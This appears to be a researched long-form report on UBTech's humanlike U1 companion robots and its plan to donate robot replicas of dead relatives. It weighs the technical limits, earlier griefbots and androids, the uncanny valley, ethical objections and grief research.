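Twenty photographs are plenty for fitting a 3D shape to a person's face if they show it from several sides at about the same age. Family albums seldom contain such a set. If the photographs span 30 years, a single shape fitted to all of them would blend the young face and the old one into a face the person never had. Someone has to choose an age, which may mean discarding most of the photographs. A daughter might want her mother as she looked before she fell ill, while her father remembers her mother at 25.

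Three minutes of voicemail is 60 times as long as the sample that VALL-E needed. The quality of the recording is a bigger limitation than its length. Traditional telephone lines cut off sound above about 3,400 hertz, where much of the hiss of an "s" lies, so the generator has to fill in the higher frequencies of her voice based on the other voices it was trained on. People also tend to be brief and a little formal when leaving a voicemail, and a clone made from such messages may sound that way in every conversation.

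The messages are the richest material. Reading them all aloud at a normal 150 words a minute would take a little over six hours. They show that the mother worried about money and called her daughter by a childhood name, but they are very little compared with decades of conversation. They are also tiny compared with the text from other people that the language model was trained on. Meta, for example, trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, 200 million times as many as this mother left. When the daughter asks about something the messages do not cover, the model draws its answer from that much larger body of text and phrases it in her mother's style.

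The software could easily get some of her opinions wrong, even though they seem to be in the record. She may have praised her daughter's fiancé in every message and confided her doubts to a sister, in which case the software would have only the praise.

Computing cannot recover her walk from still photographs and text, and the Pro could not reproduce it anyway. A more expensive body would not help much, since eWeek's *China’s UBTECH Launches Humanlike U1 Robots, Surpasses 13,000 Orders* (2026) reports that the U1 cannot manage stairs or uneven ground. Touch is missing altogether. UBTech advertises skin at body temperature, but 唐辰同学 cites a review by the business site Huxiu that found the exhibits cold. Even at 37°C, the hand would have the factory's standard shape unless UBTech also copied hers.

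A few minutes of ordinary home video would improve this replica more than another thousand text messages. It would show her face moving, seen from different angles, and record her voice as she talked to someone in the room.

If the system stored the robot's replies and drew on them freely, its source material would also shift as the robot was used. At 50 replies a day of 30 tokens each, the robot would produce 1,500 tokens a day. After 50 days it would have produced as much text as the mother left, and it would be imitating itself about as much as it imitated her.

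### UBTech's performance figures

UBTech claims that the U1 recognises more than 20 emotions with over 90 per cent accuracy. For conversation, the company gives an intuitive response time of 500 milliseconds and lip movement within 20 milliseconds of speech. The release includes no test method for any of these figures, and no published test by UBTech or anyone else has been found.

A half-second response would be quite good, and only slightly slow compared with human conversation, where the gap between speakers is typically about 200 milliseconds. But UBTech attributes the figure to the fast half of what it calls a "fast-and-slow brain". The company gives no time for the slow half, which does the deep reasoning with models of "hundreds of billions of parameters" (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). The fast half could produce a nod or a murmur, but an answer that depends on 5,000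 old messages would probably need the slow half.

The hardware suggests that the slow half runs on remote servers. The News International's *UBTech launches U1 humanoid robots for emotional companionship in China* (2026) names a Rockchip RK3588 as the processor that runs the emotional model inside the robot, whereas 丁 lists an Nvidia Jetson Orin. The robot may contain both. *Beyond a Machine* gives its speed as up to 200 trillion operations a second, which matches a version of the Jetson Orin with 32 gigabytes of memory. A model with 100 billion parameters would not fit in that memory, since it takes up 50 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte per parameter. The robot would therefore have to send the request over the internet and wait. 中国电子报 writes that all computation takes place on the device, which is hard to reconcile with a model of that size. UBTECH's phrase "minimal cloud dependency"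 allows for some use of a server.

罗 noticed no delay at the launch, but 赵 found the dialogue sluggish, and 唐辰同学 describes an obvious lag from a robot playing a receptionist. They may have tried different robots or asked different questions. A prepared introduction needs no deep reasoning, while a noisy hall with an overloaded network would slow down any other reply.

The figure for lip movement is even harder to reconcile with the launch. Viewers do not usually notice a mismatch between sound and picture of 20 milliseconds, about half the length of a frame of ordinary video. If the U1's mismatch was that small, its speech should have looked synchronised. But 赵 writes that the voice and lips were hard to match, and 唐辰同学 also found them out of step. UBTech may be measuring how quickly its controller sends the command, while the silicone takes longer to move. The lips might also start on time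 but form the wrong shape. Jiao told The News International that matching the face to speech and emotion was among the biggest challenges.

A robot that read emotions with 90 per cent accuracy and judged its owner's mood once a minute would make about 12 mistakes in a two-hour conversation. Most would be harmless, but it would matter more if the robot mistook a mourner's despair for tiredness and suggested going to bed early.

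The headline figure also doesn't show which mistakes the robot makes. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 readings come from moments of real distress, and that the robot is right 90 per cent of the time about every emotion. It detects 18 of the 20 and makes 98 mistakes in the other 980 readings. If those mistakes are spread evenly over the 19 possible wrong answers, about five will be false alarms of distress, so 18 of 23 alarms will be genuine. If the robot tends to interpret unclear faces as distress, nearly all 98 could be false alarms, and only about 18 of 116 alarms would be genuine. The robot is 90 per cent accurate in both cases, so UBTech would have to publish the results for each emotion to distinguish them.

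It would also have to say whose emotions it tested and how it determined the right answers. An actor performing sadness for a camera is much easier to read than a widower who smiles while he talks about his wife. *EmoBench-M*, which tests the emotional intelligence of AI models that process several kinds of input, argues that earlier tests based on text or still images miss the complexity of real interaction. A high score on one of those earlier tests would reveal little about how the U1 performs in someone's living room.

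It is not entirely clear what the 90 per cent refers to. *Beyond a Machine* applies "up to 90%" to the accuracy of the robot's own facial expressions, and the release also uses 90% for the share of basic human movements that the U1 can make. Michael Tam, who runs the UWORLD brand, admitted to reporters that there is a shortage of data for emotional models. According to 赵, UBTech's solution is to sell robots early and improve the model with real interactions. But 中国电子报 reports that Tam promised at the launch that the company would not train on customers' data at all. If the company keeps that promise, it will have to improve the model in other ways.

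None of these figures measures resemblance to a particular person. UBTech could test that cheaply by playing relatives pairs of short recordings, one real and one cloned, and asking them to pick the real one. If they did no better than chance, about 50 per cent, the voice would be convincing. A similar test with written replies would show whether the conversation was convincing too, as long as the true answers to some of the questions were not in the messages.

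## How does a robot replica differ from earlier simulations of the dead?

UBTech plans to put robots in people's homes that combine a chatbot's conversation with a body that looks like a particular person. By 2016, people were already chatting with software copies of the dead, which had no bodies. Japanese engineers had begun building androids (robots made to look human) that copied real people a decade earlier. Their bodies were convincing, but they were used only in laboratories, theatres and lecture halls.

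### Chatbots made from messages

Roman Mazurenko, an entrepreneur from Belarus, died in November 2015 when a car hit him in Moscow. His friend Eugenia Kuyda ran Luka, a start-up that built chatbots. Sisto's *Chatting With the Dead* describes how Kuyda spent the days after his death rereading the thousands of text messages they had exchanged since 2008. Little else remained of him because he had hardly used social media.

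Kuyda also asked Mazurenko's parents and friends for their messages. Ten people gave her more than 8,000 lines, which her engineers added to a neural network already trained on 30 million lines of ordinary Russian. In *Eugenia Kuyda*, a 2020 Lex Fridman Podcast interview, she put the total at about 10,000 messages and described the program as a retrieval model. It ranked the stored messages by how well each would answer what the user had typed, then sent the best one. If one fitted, the user read words Mazurenko had written to somebody else about something else. If none did, the bot replied in generic Russian, which *Speak, Memory* (Newton, 2016) says happened most of the time. Within months, Luka switched to a model that could recombine pieces of his messages into sentences he had never written.

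Kuyda made the bot for herself and released it in May 2016 to anyone who had Luka's app. Four friends told her it disturbed them and refused to use it, but Mazurenko's mother told Newton that she was getting to know her son better. In Masters of Scale's *Replika is building your next friend*, Kuyda calls the bot "an average of him", which seems apt because it merged what he had written to about ten people.

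Strangers also confided in the bot, which persuaded Kuyda to build Replika, a companion app that does not copy a particular person. The company says Replika has had more than 30 million users since 2017. Rödder (2026), in *AI Can’t Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One*, reports that Kuyda stepped down as Replika's chief executive in early 2025 and remains an adviser. The Mazurenko bot seems to have gradually fallen out of use without a formal end. Kuyda wrote to it about once a week in late 2016, but by 2020 she said she had used it "for a little bit".

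Four years after Kuyda's experiment, a chatbot of a dead person needed far less material. *The Jessica Simulation* (Fagone, 2021) describes how Joshua Barbeau, a Canadian freelance writer, simulated his fiancée, Jessica Pereira, who had died of liver disease in 2012 at 23. He used Project December, programmer Jason Rohrer's website for designing chatbots that ran on GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model. An account cost $5. Barbeau entered a few of Pereira's messages and a short description that took him an hour to write, and everything else came from what GPT-3 had learned from other people's writing.

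Their first conversation began at about 3 a.m. on 24 September 2020 and continued, with breaks for sleep, for ten hours. The site added each new line, his or the program's, to the text from which the program composed its next reply, so Barbeau shaped the character as he talked to it. In the transcript, he supplies most of the memory of the couple's walks. He mentions the walks and says that Pereira listened to the rapper DMX, then the program suggests a second rapper, Tupac, and he confirms it. Fagone, however, writes that the bot gave accurate details of the walks that Barbeau had not programmed in. The bot also guessed wrong, calling Pereira's youngest sister "our daughter" and making up three childhood nicknames. Barbeau forgave these mistakes because Pereira's illness had confused her too.

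Rohrer paid for the computing, so he gave each bot a fixed lifespan that the user bought in advance and could not extend. Near the end, the bot's text would become garbled, and then the conversation would end permanently. Barbeau could have started again from the same messages, but a second Jessica might have had a different temperament because Rohrer had set the program to choose its words with some randomness. Barbeau used 45 per cent of the bot's life on the first night and rationed the rest in short visits until March 2021. He did not want to watch it die, so he stopped with less than a third left.

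His story brought Project December a rush of new customers, according to The Daily Beast's *It’s a Terrible Idea to Use AI to Resurrect the Dead*, a review of a documentary about the trade. It also brought trouble with OpenAI, which told Rohrer to restrict the service or close it, according to Futurism. NDTV (2021) reported that he refused to install an automated monitoring tool and OpenAI withdrew his access to its models in September 2021. Fortune (2024) found the website still operating, charging $10 for a simulated conversation based on a questionnaire about the person. A software directory, G2's *Projectdecember Reviews*, still listed it in March 2026, though a listing is weak evidence that the service works.

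### Faces on screens

A South Korean television company gave a bereaved mother, Jang Ji-sung, a single meeting with a digital copy of her daughter Na-yeon, who had died in 2016 at the age of seven. The producers had the idea before they looked for a participant, according to Unreal Engine (2020), the website of the graphics software they used. The team spent eight months on the girl's face, body and voice, and Aju Daily reports that it recorded a child model's movements to animate her. The meeting took place in a virtual version of a park that Jang and her daughter had known.

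MBC broadcast the documentary *Meeting You* on 6 February 2020. In it, Jang wears a virtual-reality headset and touch-sensitive gloves, and weeps as she strokes Na-yeon's face. The Daily Dot describes the camera then pulling back to show her alone on a plain green set. Domus' *A woman meets her dead daughter thanks to virtual reality* (2020) reports that the meeting ends when the girl dissolves into butterflies.

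Lee (2020) reports in *'Meeting You' creator on his controversial show* that some viewers called the programme emotionally manipulative. Its director, Kim Jong-woo, says in Reuters' *Mother 'reunites' with deceased daughter in virtual reality* (2020) that the team saw its work as remembering Na-yeon rather than recreating her. His description partly fits the format, since Jang could not take the simulation home or return to it whenever she liked. MBC (2020) calls Na-yeon's story the first season. In the second, broadcast in 2021, a widower met a copy of his late wife.

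Chinese companies sell simulations of the dead that customers can keep. Seakoo Wu, the father who played a cloned voice at his son's grave, lost his only child, Xuanmo, to a stroke in 2022. Xuanmo was 22 and studying at Exeter University in Britain. Wu gathered photographs, videos and recordings and paid AI firms thousands of dollars to clone Xuanmo's face and voice. Walsh reports that the first results were rudimentary, so Wu set up a team to build a much larger database about his son. He hoped to train a virtual-reality avatar that would recognise him as its father. No report found since 2023 says whether he succeeded. Parents who have lost an only child, like Wu, are one of the groups that UBTech reportedly wants to reach with its donated robots.

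One of his former collaborators, Super Brain, charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) for a basic avatar at the end of 2023 and took about 20 days to make it. By 2024 the price had halved, and the company hoped to cut it to about $140, according to *Conversing With the Departed*, a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. The summary also covers Silicon Intelligence, a Nanjing firm that charged several hundred dollars for an avatar on a phone and several thousand for one on a tablet. Together, the two companies had served several thousand customers. At its launch price of about $25,000, a standard U1 Pro costs roughly 18 to 36 times as much as a Super Brain avatar did in 2024, and UBTech would still have to customize its face to look like the person.

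Some of Super Brain's customers wanted a copy of a living person, such as a parent with no time for a child or, in one case, a woman's former boyfriend. The company also offers video calls in which an employee speaks while software replaces the employee's face and voice with those of the person copied. Because the employee decides what to say, these calls avoid one weakness of the automatic avatars, whose language models struggled with the dialects that many older Chinese people speak.

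No figures from 2025 or 2026 are available for either company, but at least one much larger firm has considered the idea. The New World reports that Meta, which owns Facebook, obtained a patent on 30 December 2025 for a language model that would post and reply on behalf of an absent user, including a dead one. Companies patent many things they never build, so the patent is weak evidence of Meta's plans.

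### Androids of real people

Hiroshi Ishiguro, a roboticist at Osaka University, built an android copy of himself, Geminoid HI-1, in 2006. In conversation, an operator in another room spoke through it, and its lips moved with the operator's. Books on Asia's *Review—How Human is Human?* (2021) lists several later androids, including copies of his daughter, a newscaster and the television personality Matsuko Deluxe. Ishiguro was still exhibiting androids at the Osaka World Expo in 2025.

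The roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro had cosmetic surgery to keep looking like his first robot copy, because he had aged and its face had not. A bereaved family would also age while the robot stayed the same. If UBTech copied a man who died at 40, the robot would still look 40 when his widow was 70.

Ishiguro also modeled an android on Katsura Beichō, a master of rakugo, the Japanese art of comic storytelling. The android was made in 2012, when Beichō was in his eighties, three years before he died.

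Ishiguro's laboratory has also copied the novelist Natsume Soseki, who died in 1916. Nishogakusha University in Tokyo, where Soseki had studied in 1881, wanted an android of him for its 140th anniversary (SoraNews24, 2016). According to Osaka University's *Android portrait of literary legend Natsume Soseki completed* (2016), the robot would read his books aloud, reproduce his lectures and help researchers study how society accepts androids. His grandson supplied the voice. At its unveiling on 8 December 2016, the android bowed and spoke but could not walk (Makery, *I am an android*, 2016). Its range of movement was therefore similar to what a replica on a U1 Pro would have.

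The android's audience was very different, though, because hardly anyone alive in 2016 had met Soseki, so almost nobody could object that he had never talked like that. Nobody had to live with the android either, and the university could store and repair it for as long as the university wanted.

The closest precedent for UBTech's plan is the Digital Shaman Project, an artwork in which the Japanese artist Etsuko Ichihara put a 3D-printed mask of a person's face on a household robot. While the person is still alive, Ichihara interviews them and records their messages, physical characteristics, and head and hand movements (KOAA, 2018). After the person dies, the family installs the resulting program in the robot, which imitates the person's speech and gestures.

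The program runs for 49 days, the traditional period of Buddhist mourning in Japan. Ars Electronica's *Digital Shaman Project* explains that, in Buddhist belief, a dead person takes that long to enter the next life. On the last day the robot says goodbye and the program shuts down, according to STARTS Prize's *Digital Shaman Project*. Ichihara exhibited the work from 2016 and won an honorary mention for it at the Prix Ars Electronica in 2018, according to Yebizo's *ICHIHARA Etsuko*. The project is useful as a design, but no account has been found of a bereaved family keeping the robot for all 49 days, so it can't show how people would live with such a robot.

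### What a body in the home adds

Touch is the most obvious addition. Jang's gloves could give her some sensation, but there was no child on the set to hold. A U1 has a physical body, so a daughter could stroke the cheek of her mother's replica or sit with an arm around its shoulders. The Pro's fingers probably have no motors, however, so the replica could not close them around her hand.

A robot also occupies space that other people use. Barbeau talked to his chatbot alone, in a basement flat, and told Pereira's family about it only when a reporter wanted to interview him. Pereira's mother, Karen, did not object but chose not to read the transcripts. If he had owned a robot with her daughter's face, Karen could have avoided it only by staying away from his home or asking him to hide it. Avoiding a robot is harder still within one household, where a father who finds comfort in a copy of his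 son may share a living room with a wife who cannot bear to look at it.

Barbeau also decided when each conversation took place. Project December required him to type the first line, and at one point he left the bot alone for a few months. UBTech advertises the U1's ability to speak first. That makes sense for an invented companion, since a lonely person may want someone else to start the conversation. But a replica of a dead husband could speak to his widow when she isn't expecting it, such as when she comes in with the shopping or has a new partner with her. She could presumably switch the feature off, but UBTech hasn't said what settings a donated replica would have.

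It is less clear that a body makes the illusion stronger. The grieving user of a text chatbot imagines the face, the voice and the pauses, and imagination can be very generous. A robot replaces all of that with something definite, which may be wrong. Barbeau could interpret the bot's confusion as Jessica's own. He might have found it harder to excuse a mouth that moved out of time with the words, as visitors saw at the U1's launch. On the other hand, a body can sit quietly. A chatbot has to produce words to be there at all, whereas a replica that is merely sitting in its usual chair, turning its head when someone walks in, might feel like company without making any claims about the past. That is a guess, because nobody has published a comparison of the two with bereaved people. (Whether either one helps them is a separate question.)

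### Storing a replica or getting rid of it

Commentators on digital resurrection often mention "Be Right Back", a 2013 episode of the British television series *Black Mirror*. A woman named Martha subscribes to a service that imitates her dead partner, Ash, first by text message, then on the phone, and finally as an android that looks just like him. Martha cannot stand the small ways the android differs from Ash, but it is too much like him for her to part with, so she locks it in the attic. Kuyda, who saw the episode after Mazurenko's death, wondered aloud to Newton whether such a bot was a way of letting go or "just having a dead person in your attic".

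The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence of how mourners behave, but storing an unwanted replica would be a practical problem. Barbeau could leave his chatbot on a website and never look at it again. To put a U1 Pro in the attic, someone would have to carry a robot that weighs at least 35 kg and looks like their parent or child up the stairs, and the next person to open the door would find it.

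Throwing the robot away may be worse. The battery and motors have to go to a recycling centre, so the family would have to hand the robot over with its face attached or remove the face first. If they sold it second-hand, a stranger could end up with a replica of their mother. Ichihara's design makes disposal easier because the face is a separate mask on an ordinary household robot. A family could keep or bury the mask and return the robot. UBTech could do something similar by building its replicas with a removable head or skin.

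Owners have grown attached even to robots that don't resemble anyone. Sony made about 150,000 of its AIBO robot dogs between 1999 and 2006 and stopped repairing them in 2014. Ars Electronica's *Please Don’t Die “Entertainment Robot AIBO”* reports that former Sony engineers still offered unofficial repairs, and that since 2015 a Japanese temple had held services for AIBOs that no longer worked. Because AIBO was mass-produced, an owner could look for spare parts in another one, whereas a replica's skin and face would be unique.

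A replica could also lose most of its ability to converse long before its body wore out. Rohrer lost GPT-3 when the company that provided it ended his access, and a U1 that sends difficult questions to remote servers would similarly depend on UBTech. If the servers closed, the family might be left with a robot that still blinked and turned its head but could say little.

Unlike the makers of *Meeting You*, Project December and the Digital Shaman Project, UBTech has announced no time limit for its replicas. It also does not appear to have published any plan for taking one back, repairing its face, or keeping its software running if the company stops making the U1.

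## Why did TechRadar and other critics reject the idea?

The consumer technology site TechRadar rejected the replicas a day after the launch. Ulanoff (2026), in *UBTech just introduced its first full-size Ultra-Bionic humanoid robot*, calls robot replicas of loved ones "a hard no" in the headline and the U1 "An imperfect combo of cool and creepy" in the subheading. Ulanoff also claims in the headline that replicas are what UBTech "really wants" to make, which goes beyond the evidence, since the planned donations are a tiny fraction of the orders UBTech claims for its standard robots. In the summary, Ulanoff suggests more cautiously that the U1 "could eventually be configured" to look like someone who has died.

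Elton Jones of Tom's Guide had a similar reaction. Jones thinks the standard U1 still has an "uncanny valley look", and shudders at the thought of a robot following its owner around with the face of a loved one, "dead or alive". Jones would apparently find a copy of a living relative just as unwelcome as a copy of a dead one. In the Digital Trends article *China's UBTech unveils eerily lifelike companion robots*, Mehrotra (2026) uses a milder word for much the same unease.

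UBTech has not shown a replica in public, so all three writers were reacting to its stock characters and to an idea.

### Mourning, consent and money

Two other critics object for reasons that depend much less on how the robot looks. Marr (2026), in *Would You Bring A Dead Loved One Back As An AI Robot?*, and 艾, in the Economic Observer essay, both think a replica could interfere with mourning. 艾 argues that a death ends a relationship and that the survivor must live with the loss. A machine that keeps the conversation going lets the survivor postpone the farewell.

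Marr, who writes about business and technology, also objects to the lack of consent. A company could build a replica from recordings and online traces without involving the person, and the dead cannot object. Marr allows that a copy of a historical figure or a consenting celebrity might be harmless. He also worries that criminals could use physical deepfakes (convincing imitations of real people) that walk among us. That worry is premature for the U1, because the Pro cannot walk and the Ultra cannot climb stairs.

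艾 also objects that UBTech profits from loneliness, because lonelier users depend more on the robot and the company earns more as a result. This objection applies more directly to the robots UBTech sells than to the replicas it plans to give away, unless the gifts later lead to fees or paid copies.

Bai Huiren, who teaches philosophy at Zhejiang University, questions whether the robots need to look human. Bai told 顾 that pets and plants can also give steady emotional support, and that companies make robots look human largely for commercial reasons and because people find a human form easy to understand. Bai also worries that users will come to see obedience as the ideal in a close relationship. An obedient replica would also be inaccurate if the person it copies used to argue.

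### The case from UBTech and its supporters

UBTech's executives defend the U1 as companionship for people who lack it. 谢 quotes chief executive Zhou Jian as saying that the robot will never tell its owners they are annoying and will play whatever they want. The company also argues that Chinese authorities support and recognise emotional companionship as a direction for robots, according to TechNode's *UBTECH says full size humanoid robots typically run for only two to four hours* (2026).

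Michael Tam of UWORLD told 罗 that UBTech had begun building its ethics oversight system in 2023 without waiting for others. Zhou added that the company had started research on the ethical, legal and psychological questions that robots raise, and that this work might one day become a standard. 顾 calls the ethics committee hasty because UBTech set it up on 30 June, the day of the launch, and had begun recruiting outside advisers only a week earlier. Both accounts could be true, but the committee had no time to examine a donation programme that UBTech announced the same day.

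Some Chinese social media users were enthusiastic. One woman wrote on Xiaohongshu that she would gladly buy a robot that gave her emotional support, reminded her to take her medicine and called an ambulance when she fell ill. She said a companion that would never betray or abandon her was worth the price, especially if she could customize its appearance. Global Times also quotes a critic on Weibo, who wrote that people would pay a fortune for an endlessly gentle machine but want to leave a real relationship as soon as there is friction.

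The woman on Xiaohongshu was not asking for a copy of anyone, though. Li and Chen report that much of the Chinese discussion concerned "cyber boyfriends" and "cyber girlfriends". The Online Citizen's *Chinese robotics company teases human-like robots with emotional AI* (2026) found opinion divided in early June, but that was three weeks before UBTech announced the donated copies. This enthusiasm shows that some people want an invented companion that stays, but not that they want a robot replica of someone who has died.

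The closest thing to a defence of copying a real person came from outside UBTech. Kristen, an executive at a Hangzhou AI company who gave 谢 only that name, said software trained on people's own words and ways of thinking can already preserve and extend "a real me". She has a product to promote, and her example is a person who wants to be copied. UBTech's executives have praised companionship in general but do not appear to have argued publicly for copying the dead.

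### The uncanny valley

Jones complains of an "uncanny valley look", a phrase that comes from the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori. In 1970 Mori proposed that people like robots more as they become more humanlike, until the robots are almost human and liking suddenly turns into unease or disgust. This drop is the "valley", and liking recovers only when the likeness is nearly perfect.

Mori gave the example of an artificial hand that can pass for real at a glance but startles anyone who shakes it, because its grip is limp and cold. He also put corpses in the uncanny valley, and thought that movement would deepen the drop, making a moving corpse worse than a still one. He drew his curve from intuition, without measurements.

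In 2021, Alexander Diel, Sarah Weigelt and Karl MacDorman pooled the results of 72 studies of the idea and found a large average effect of about one standard deviation. If ratings follow a bell curve, this means that about 84 per cent of the ratings for the comparison figures are better than the average rating for the uncanny ones. The effect was about one and a half standard deviations in experiments that distorted faces.

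Some of that research used artificial blends of human and robot faces, which may look odd for reasons unrelated to robots. Maya Mathur and David Reichling avoided this problem in 2016 by using photographs of 80 real robots. Volunteers rated how human and how likeable each face was, and the ratings roughly followed Mori's curve. The volunteers also trusted the robots in the valley with less money in an investment game, which suggests that the effect, at least with pictures, was more than a matter of taste.

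The timing of facial movements matters as well. In a 2023 experiment by Diel, Wataru Sato and colleagues, 64 people watched emotional expressions on human, android and computer-generated faces. The expressions generally looked more uncanny when parts of the face moved out of step with one another, even on real humans. The experiment did not test speech, but it suggests that the U1's badly synchronised lips could disturb people however realistic its skin looks.

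Tam claimed at the launch that the U1 was more than 90 per cent lifelike. If Mori was right, this may be a drawback, because the uncanny valley lies close to full likeness. A viewer of the livestream commented that the robot looked like a person from a distance but was obviously a machine up close.

There is also evidence against the theory. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues (2009) had people meet either Hiroshi Ishiguro or the android copy he had made of himself. Participants could tell that the android was less human, but did not like it significantly less. The experiment was small and could easily have missed a moderate difference, but it is one of the few that compared a robot replica with the person it copied.

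### Does a familiar face make it worse?

Knowing a face well probably does make flaws in a replica more unsettling. Diel and Michael Lewis (2022) distorted photographs of celebrities step by step, using some who were familiar to the participants and some who were not. Participants were more sensitive to distortions in the familiar faces and found those distorted faces more uncanny. Celebrities are a fairly weak test, since a widow has seen her husband's face far more often, and from much closer, than any film star's.

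Yoshi-Taka Matsuda and colleagues (2012) showed infants pictures of their mother, of a stranger, and of a face that blended the two. The infants looked longer at the mother and the stranger than at the blend. How long a baby looks is only an indirect sign of what it feels, but the result also suggests that a half-familiar face can be less attractive than a completely strange one.

Capgras delusion, a rare psychiatric condition, may explain why critics rejected the idea. People who have it recognise a relative's face but seem to lack the feeling that normally comes with it, so they conclude that the relative has been replaced by an impostor. A replica might produce a mild version of this in a healthy person, although that person would be correct that the replica is not their relative.

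Close relatives, however, have a reason to overlook faults that would put a stranger off, as Seakoo Wu and Joshua Barbeau did with their rough copies. The same copy can also affect people differently. The Mazurenko bot disturbed some of Mazurenko's friends but not his mother.

First impressions may also fade. Jakub Złotowski and colleagues (2015) had people talk several times with either an android or a plainly mechanical robot, and both robots seemed less eerie as the conversations went on. A few laboratory sessions are very different from months at home with a copy of one's mother, but the result is still a reason not to rely too much on a journalist's immediate discomfort at a launch video.

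No published experiment has tested a robot replica on people who are mourning the person it copies, so all of this is an extrapolation.

### From "this repels me" to "this is wrong"

The uncanny valley cannot fully explain the "hard no". According to Mori's theory, the unease should disappear once the likeness is good enough, so UBTech could solve the problem with better motors and silicone. But many people would find a perfect copy of their dead father worse than a clumsy one. They object to the substitution itself, and better engineering would only strengthen that objection.

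That objection may be a moral one, but revulsion alone does not establish it. To conclude that replicas are probably wrong, critics would have to show that most people find them repellent and that what repels most people in this way is usually wrong. No good survey supports the first claim, and the main disagreement is over the second.

Its best-known defender is the American bioethicist Leon Kass, who argued against human cloning in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997). He thought people rightly recoil from, among other things, conceiving a child as an exact replacement for one who had died, which is uncomfortably close to giving a robot son to parents who have lost their only child. Kass argued that in some important cases revulsion expresses a wisdom that people cannot fully put into words. He admitted that revulsion is not an argument, and that people now calmly accept some things that once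 repelled them.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum replied to this kind of reasoning in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004). She pointed out that people have felt sincere disgust at Jews, gay men and members of lower castes, and have used it to justify cruelty toward them. Many people were once just as repelled by marriages between black and white Americans. If revulsion misled people so badly in those cases, it can't be a reliable guide by itself.

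A more modest position is to treat revulsion as a warning, like a smoke alarm, which is a good reason to check for a fire but doesn't prove there is one. Someone who recoils from a replica should ask what is wrong with it, such as whether it deceives the mourner or uses a person's face against their wishes. If there is such a reason, it can support the objection on its own. If a careful search finds none, the objection becomes much weaker.

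Some of it remains, because some convictions about the dead are hard to explain in terms of harm. Suppose a man with no living relatives dies, and a stranger uses his skull as an ashtray. Nobody suffers, yet most people would think the stranger had done something wrong, and they would be more certain of that than of any theory about why. A defender of Kass could say the same about replicas. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because the stranger treats the dead man with contempt, whereas a family that orders a replica usually acts out of love.

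It also matters who feels the revulsion. Jones can refuse to own a U1 and has done so. A journalist's disgust is a poor reason to forbid a widow something that comforts her. The distress of a relative who has to live with the replica counts for more, because it is a real harm whether or not the relative can justify it.

The usual reply to all these objections is that people have got used to other likenesses of the dead. Many Chinese families keep a framed portrait of a deceased parent or grandparent, and *Conversing With the Departed* describes Chinese avatars as a modern equivalent. Marr considers the same comparison with paintings, photographs and home videos. History only partly supports this reply, because some likenesses have become less accepted over time. Nineteenth-century families in Europe and America paid photographers for portraits of dead children, sometimes posed as if asleep,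 and many people now find those pictures disturbing. Whether people are comfortable with a practice does not settle whether it is harmful or wrong.

Marr thinks the comparison with photographs fails because a robot, unlike a picture, can act in the world. For a U1 Pro, which stays in its chair, the more important difference is that it talks and says things the person never said. People might well get used to a silent figure, as they have to waxworks. Their experience with photographs is a much poorer guide to living with a copy that tells a widow what her husband would have thought of her new partner.

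## Does a replica help or harm someone who is grieving?

No study has examined bereaved people living with a robot replica, so any answer has to rely on theories of grief and on research on chatbots, recordings and much simpler robots. The theories disagree about how a replica would affect someone who is grieving.

### Letting go, holding on and moving between the two

In *Mourning and Melancholia* (1917), the best-known statement of the older view, Sigmund Freud argued that a mourner has to withdraw attachment from the dead person, memory by memory, before being free to love somebody else. Later therapists turned this into advice to say goodbye and move on. If they were right, a robot copy of a dead husband would be especially harmful to a widow, because it would answer whenever she talked to him. Freud's own experience did not fit his theory well, though. In 1929, nine years after his daughter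 Sophie died, he wrote to a friend that nothing could replace such a loss, and that this was how it should be.

In *Continuing Bonds* (1996), Dennis Klass, Phyllis Silverman and Steven Nickman challenged the advice to let go of the dead. Researchers who contributed to the book had met bereaved children who still talked to a dead parent, and parents who kept a place in the family for a dead child. Most of these people were coping reasonably well. The book gave its name to the view that mourners can healthily keep an inner relationship with the dead, for instance by looking after their possessions or imagining what they would have said.

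This view, which supporters of griefbots often cite, supports their case less than it seems to. Nigel Field and Charles Filanosky (2010) distinguished internalised bonds, in which the mourner draws on the dead person as a remembered guide, from externalised ones, such as briefly hearing the person's voice in the house. In their survey of about 500 bereaved people, internalised bonds were associated with personal growth, while externalised bonds were more common after violent deaths and among people who felt responsible for the death. These are correlations, and a shocking death could cause both the voices and the distress. Still, a talking replica is plainly external. It might help a widow remember her husband, or she might come to rely on it instead of her own memory.

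Margaret Stroebe and Henk Schut proposed the dual-process model of grief in 1999. They think mourners have to deal both with the loss itself, for example by crying over old letters, and with what the death has changed, such as who does the tax return. People who cope well move back and forth between the two and sometimes rest from both, while people who get stuck on one have trouble coping.

According to this model, the effect of a replica depends on when and how the mourner uses it. A widow who switches it on for an hour on Sunday evenings may be facing her loss in manageable doses. If it starts a conversation while she is trying to do her tax return, it pulls her attention back to her loss. She could also use it to avoid grief by carrying on as though her husband were still at home. *Postmortem avatars in grief therapy* (2026) applies both the dual-process model and continuing bonds to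 copies of the dead used in treatment, where a therapist can notice which of these is happening.

### When grief does not ease

Most mourners need no treatment, but some develop prolonged grief disorder, in which intense grief persists and disrupts daily life. Under the American diagnostic manual, DSM-5-TR, it can be diagnosed only if the death was at least 12 months ago, or six months ago for children and adolescents. The person must have longed intensely for the one who died, or been preoccupied with them, nearly every day for at least the past month. They must also have at least three of eight other symptoms, which include disbelief, numbness, loneliness and avoidance of reminders. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 sets the minimum at six months for everyone. Both manuals also require the grief to exceed what is normal in the person's culture.

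People diagnosed with prolonged grief disorder can have very different symptoms. Lenferink, Hövelmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Symptom heterogeneity of DSM-5-TR prolonged grief disorder*, count 657 possible symptom combinations. A patient must have at least one of the two main symptoms, which can happen in 3 ways, and at least three of the other eight, which can happen in 219 ways. One patient may avoid every photograph of her son, while another spends hours looking at photographs of hers. A replica would probably affect these two patients quite differently.

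About one bereaved person in ten is usually estimated to develop the disorder, although *The sound of grief* (2024) gives a figure of about 7 per cent. The rate depends heavily on the cause of death. *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites rates of 9.8 per cent after natural deaths and 49 per cent after unnatural ones such as accidents, suicide and violence. It also describes parents who have lost an only child as particularly vulnerable. UBTech therefore seems to have included among its first recipients a group in which it should expect a good deal of severe grief.

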